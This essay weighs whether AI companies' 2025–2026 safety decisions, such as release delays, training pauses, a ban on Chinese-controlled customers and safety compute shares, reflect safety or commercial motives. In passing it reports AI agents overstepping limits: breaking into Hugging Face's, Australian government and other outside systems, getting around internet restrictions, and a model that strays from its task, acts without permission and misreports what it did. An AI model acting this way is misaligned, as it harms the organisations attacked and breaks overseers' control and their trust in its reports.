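In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it reduce its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. The 2023 version had allowed OpenAI to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. To use the new clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to it. It must also announce the reduction and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

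OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards can do less good once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. TechCrunch linked the clause to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly, and critics have long warned that such exceptions lead to a race to the bottom. The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's may not prevent one. If the rival's safeguards stop 40% of attempted misuse and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 50% and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk ought to rule out such a large reduction, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

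OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy because it applies only after a rival has acted. Anthropic promises to delay only if it knows that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Other developers have reasoned similarly. Meta's 2025 framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger already posed by other companies' models might not count. Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

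If companies set safety policies to protect sales, we would expect exceptions like these, because a restriction loses the most sales when customers can switch to a rival without it. But a company worried only about safety could want these exceptions too. OpenAI's motive would be easier to judge if the company used the clause, because it would have to say which rival had changed the level of danger and by how much.

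### Which sales has Anthropic turned away?

In late October 2026, Amodei published a list of decisions that he said had helped safety and been "very costly to us commercially". He was replying to Calvin, whose list of Anthropic's conduct included its huge computing contracts, its use of Claude to speed up AI research and the new Responsible Scaling Policy. Each man chose examples that suited his case, so counting them would prove little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's decisions had substantial costs, but he thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled the company to make them.

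The best example on Amodei's list is a ban on Chinese-controlled customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China. It already barred customers inside China, so the new rule mainly affected Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue. This is unusually good evidence because Anthropic gave the estimate when it announced the ban, before anyone could see how customers or the government would respond.

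Anthropic may have lost less than this. In August 2025 it was so short of computing power that it put weekly limits on its heaviest subscribers, and it could have used some of the capacity freed by the ban for other customers. The ban might also have made it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Amodei says distillation is not a major commercial threat, though he would have reason to play it down here.

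Anthropic could also have hoped to please the US government, since it expected its public-sector sales to grow quickly. But five months later it risked those sales by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and a company mainly trying to win goodwill in Washington would probably have accepted them. The ban is therefore fairly strong evidence of a motive other than revenue. Because that motive was largely national security, the ban is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat a dangerous but profitable model. The ban was still in force when Amodei replied to Calvin, and Amodei believed no other frontier developer had one like it.

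Amodei also mentioned Anthropic's filters for biological weapons, which block many harmless requests in order to miss very few dangerous ones. He says that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Fear of liability could explain the filters, since an attack traced to Claude might ruin the company, but rivals face a similar danger and, by Amodei's account, have chosen looser filters. Anthropic seems either to think an attack is more likely or to care more about preventing one. Nobody outside the company knows how much business the filters have lost it.

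### Was withholding Mythos a sacrifice?

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not offer one to the general public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected partners, such as the members of Project Glasswing, could use these models. Amodei says it would have been "much more economically rational" to sell the model to everyone, and that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead. He gave no figure, but if a general release had added 5% to Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, the delay would have cost about $580 million that quarter.

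The company may not have had enough computing power to make those sales. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $30 billion in early April, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #163*. A company growing that fast will struggle to find enough chips, and any chips running Mythos would have been unavailable for its other models, which customers kept buying even though Mythos was not on general sale.

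Releasing Mythos immediately could also have been disastrous for Anthropic. Mowshowitz wrote that the model had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that a release would probably "break the internet". Lawsuits and government restrictions would have followed, so a developer that cared only about profit might have waited too.

It might not have waited four months, though, since rivals were only a few months behind and could have taken the customers who wanted such a model. To measure the sacrifice, we would need to know when Anthropic had enough computing power for a general release. If it had enough in April but waited until June for safeguards, the delay was expensive. If it didn't have enough until June, it couldn't have made a general release any sooner, even without waiting for safeguards.

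Anthropic kept updating Mythos and Fable in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the effects "costly delays", again without giving an estimate.

### Why did OpenAI stop training its models?

OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. In July 2026 its AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause on training and testing its most capable models.

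By 17 November OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The wider pause therefore lasted less than eight weeks. OpenAI has not said what the pause cost, and it could have used some of its training chips to serve customers in the meantime.

The pauses are weak evidence of a safety motive, because the legal danger was obvious and a profit-seeking company would probably have paused too. In June an OpenAI agent that was researching health spending gained access to four Australian government systems. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that the Australian authorities criticised the company for taking almost three months to tell them. If OpenAI had continued training in the same way and another agent had broken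 into a hospital's systems, its managers could hardly have claimed not to know the risk.

Anthropic was in a similar position in August. After its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, it stopped external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also had good legal reasons to do so.

### Did OpenAI give up revenue by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra?

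In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's requirements for keeping to its task, getting permission for its actions and telling the user what it had done. An AI agent with these faults is dangerous and also a bad product. A bank that asks an agent to check invoices doesn't want it to explore the payroll system and then misreport what it did.

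OpenAI also had a substitute, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun selling in September, so it lost only the extra sales that an improved version would have brought. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said outperformed Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If customers waited for the better version, OpenAI lost perhaps six weeks of those extra sales and avoided the expense of supporting a faulty product.

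The decision still took some discipline. OpenAI was raising money and competing with Anthropic, which was about to go public, and it could have released the model with a warning. It chose to disappoint customers briefly rather than risk a failure that would have embarrassed it in front of governments that were already watching. Safety and long-term profit both favoured the decision, so it is weak evidence of which one motivated OpenAI.

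### How expensive was Anthropic's six-week delay?

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he said no safety incident had caused the delay. He wanted to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on human intentions and values. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

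The delay's cost depends on how much of Anthropic's growth comes from new models. If revenue were tripling every year and the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 12% lower at any later date. At the revenue level of the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $2 billion a quarter. The real cost is probably lower, because Anthropic can keep selling its existing models and may make up some of the lost time.

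Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's value, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because they may have been responding to rumours that they took as a sign of strong technology. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. In any case, Amodei could not have known how the market would react, so the rise is poor evidence that he expected to profit.

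Anthropic had other reasons to act. Several safety researchers had recently broken with it, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day of the listing. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. A delay might reassure researchers it wanted to keep. Stolen model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would also be valuable to competitors, so better security protects revenue as well as the public.

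Still, this delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses. No recent incident forced it, and the Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require it. Anthropic also said it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those people are expensive and hard to replace. But the announcement came only after the share sale, and by early December it was unclear whether Anthropic would extend the delay if its safeguards were not ready in January.

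Amodei's plans also show how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone. He proposed that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. The shorter wait fits his argument that slowing down works best when everyone does it, but it is less than a quarter of the delay he proposed for the industry.

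Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes has and sometimes hasn't. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. He welcomes their progress but says neither company has fully provided that access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

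### How much computing power goes to safety?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 6% of the company's research computing went to safety in the week of 13–20 July 2026. This figure is useful because how a company uses its resources is harder to fake than a statement. The paper presents it as one of several measures that could help the public follow AI development.

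The figure covers only research, not the computing power that Anthropic uses to serve customers. If research took half of the company's total computing power, safety research would take about 3% of that total. But Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If such work took 10% of research computing, assigning half of it to safety would raise safety's share of research computing from 6% to 11%, so the result depends heavily on how the company classifies its projects.

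News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as safety's share of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing power that went to AI-driven research. Only the first reading would mean that Anthropic's AI agents devoted a larger share of their computing power to safety than the company did overall.

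Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort. A researcher can spend months looking for a flaw in a safety test and use very few chips, while one training run can use thousands. The staff Anthropic moved in the autumn may therefore be a larger commitment than the 6% suggests, although it hasn't said what share of its researchers they are.

Anthropic encouraged other developers to publish similar figures, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not regularly publish one to compare with its 6%. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The pledge is not the same measure as Anthropic's weekly share, but its failure is a good reason to prefer records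 of spending to plans.

Even an accurate share would not show why a company spends the money, since some safety research also helps it sell its models. Moving computing power from a profitable product to research on a danger that customers never notice would be much better evidence of a safety motive.

In the table below, strong evidence means that revenue and the stated aim clearly conflicted and that the commercial alternatives explain the decision poorly.

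| Case | Likely effect of the decision on revenue | Decision | Evidence on motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rival-release clause, April 2025 | Protects sales if a less careful rival releases first | Loosened its rules, with conditions | Weak, because either motive would explain it |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms, September 2025 | Down by the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Gave up sales | Fairly strong for a motive other than revenue, mainly national security |
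| Anthropic's biological filters | Down by an unknown amount | Kept strict filters | Moderate for safety, since rivals reportedly chose looser ones |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Avoids possible future losses | Dropped the promise | Strong that rivals mattered, weak on whether profit or safety came first |
| Restricted access to Mythos, February to June 2026 | Probably down, unless computing power was too scarce | Delayed general release | Moderate for safety |
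| Both companies' pauses after security incidents, August to November 2026 | Down at first, but with less legal risk | Paused some training | Weak |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Slightly down, with GPT-6 Astra still on sale | Cancelled it and released GPT-6.2 in November | Weak |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | Probably down, although the shares rose | Delayed training by at least six weeks | Moderate for safety |
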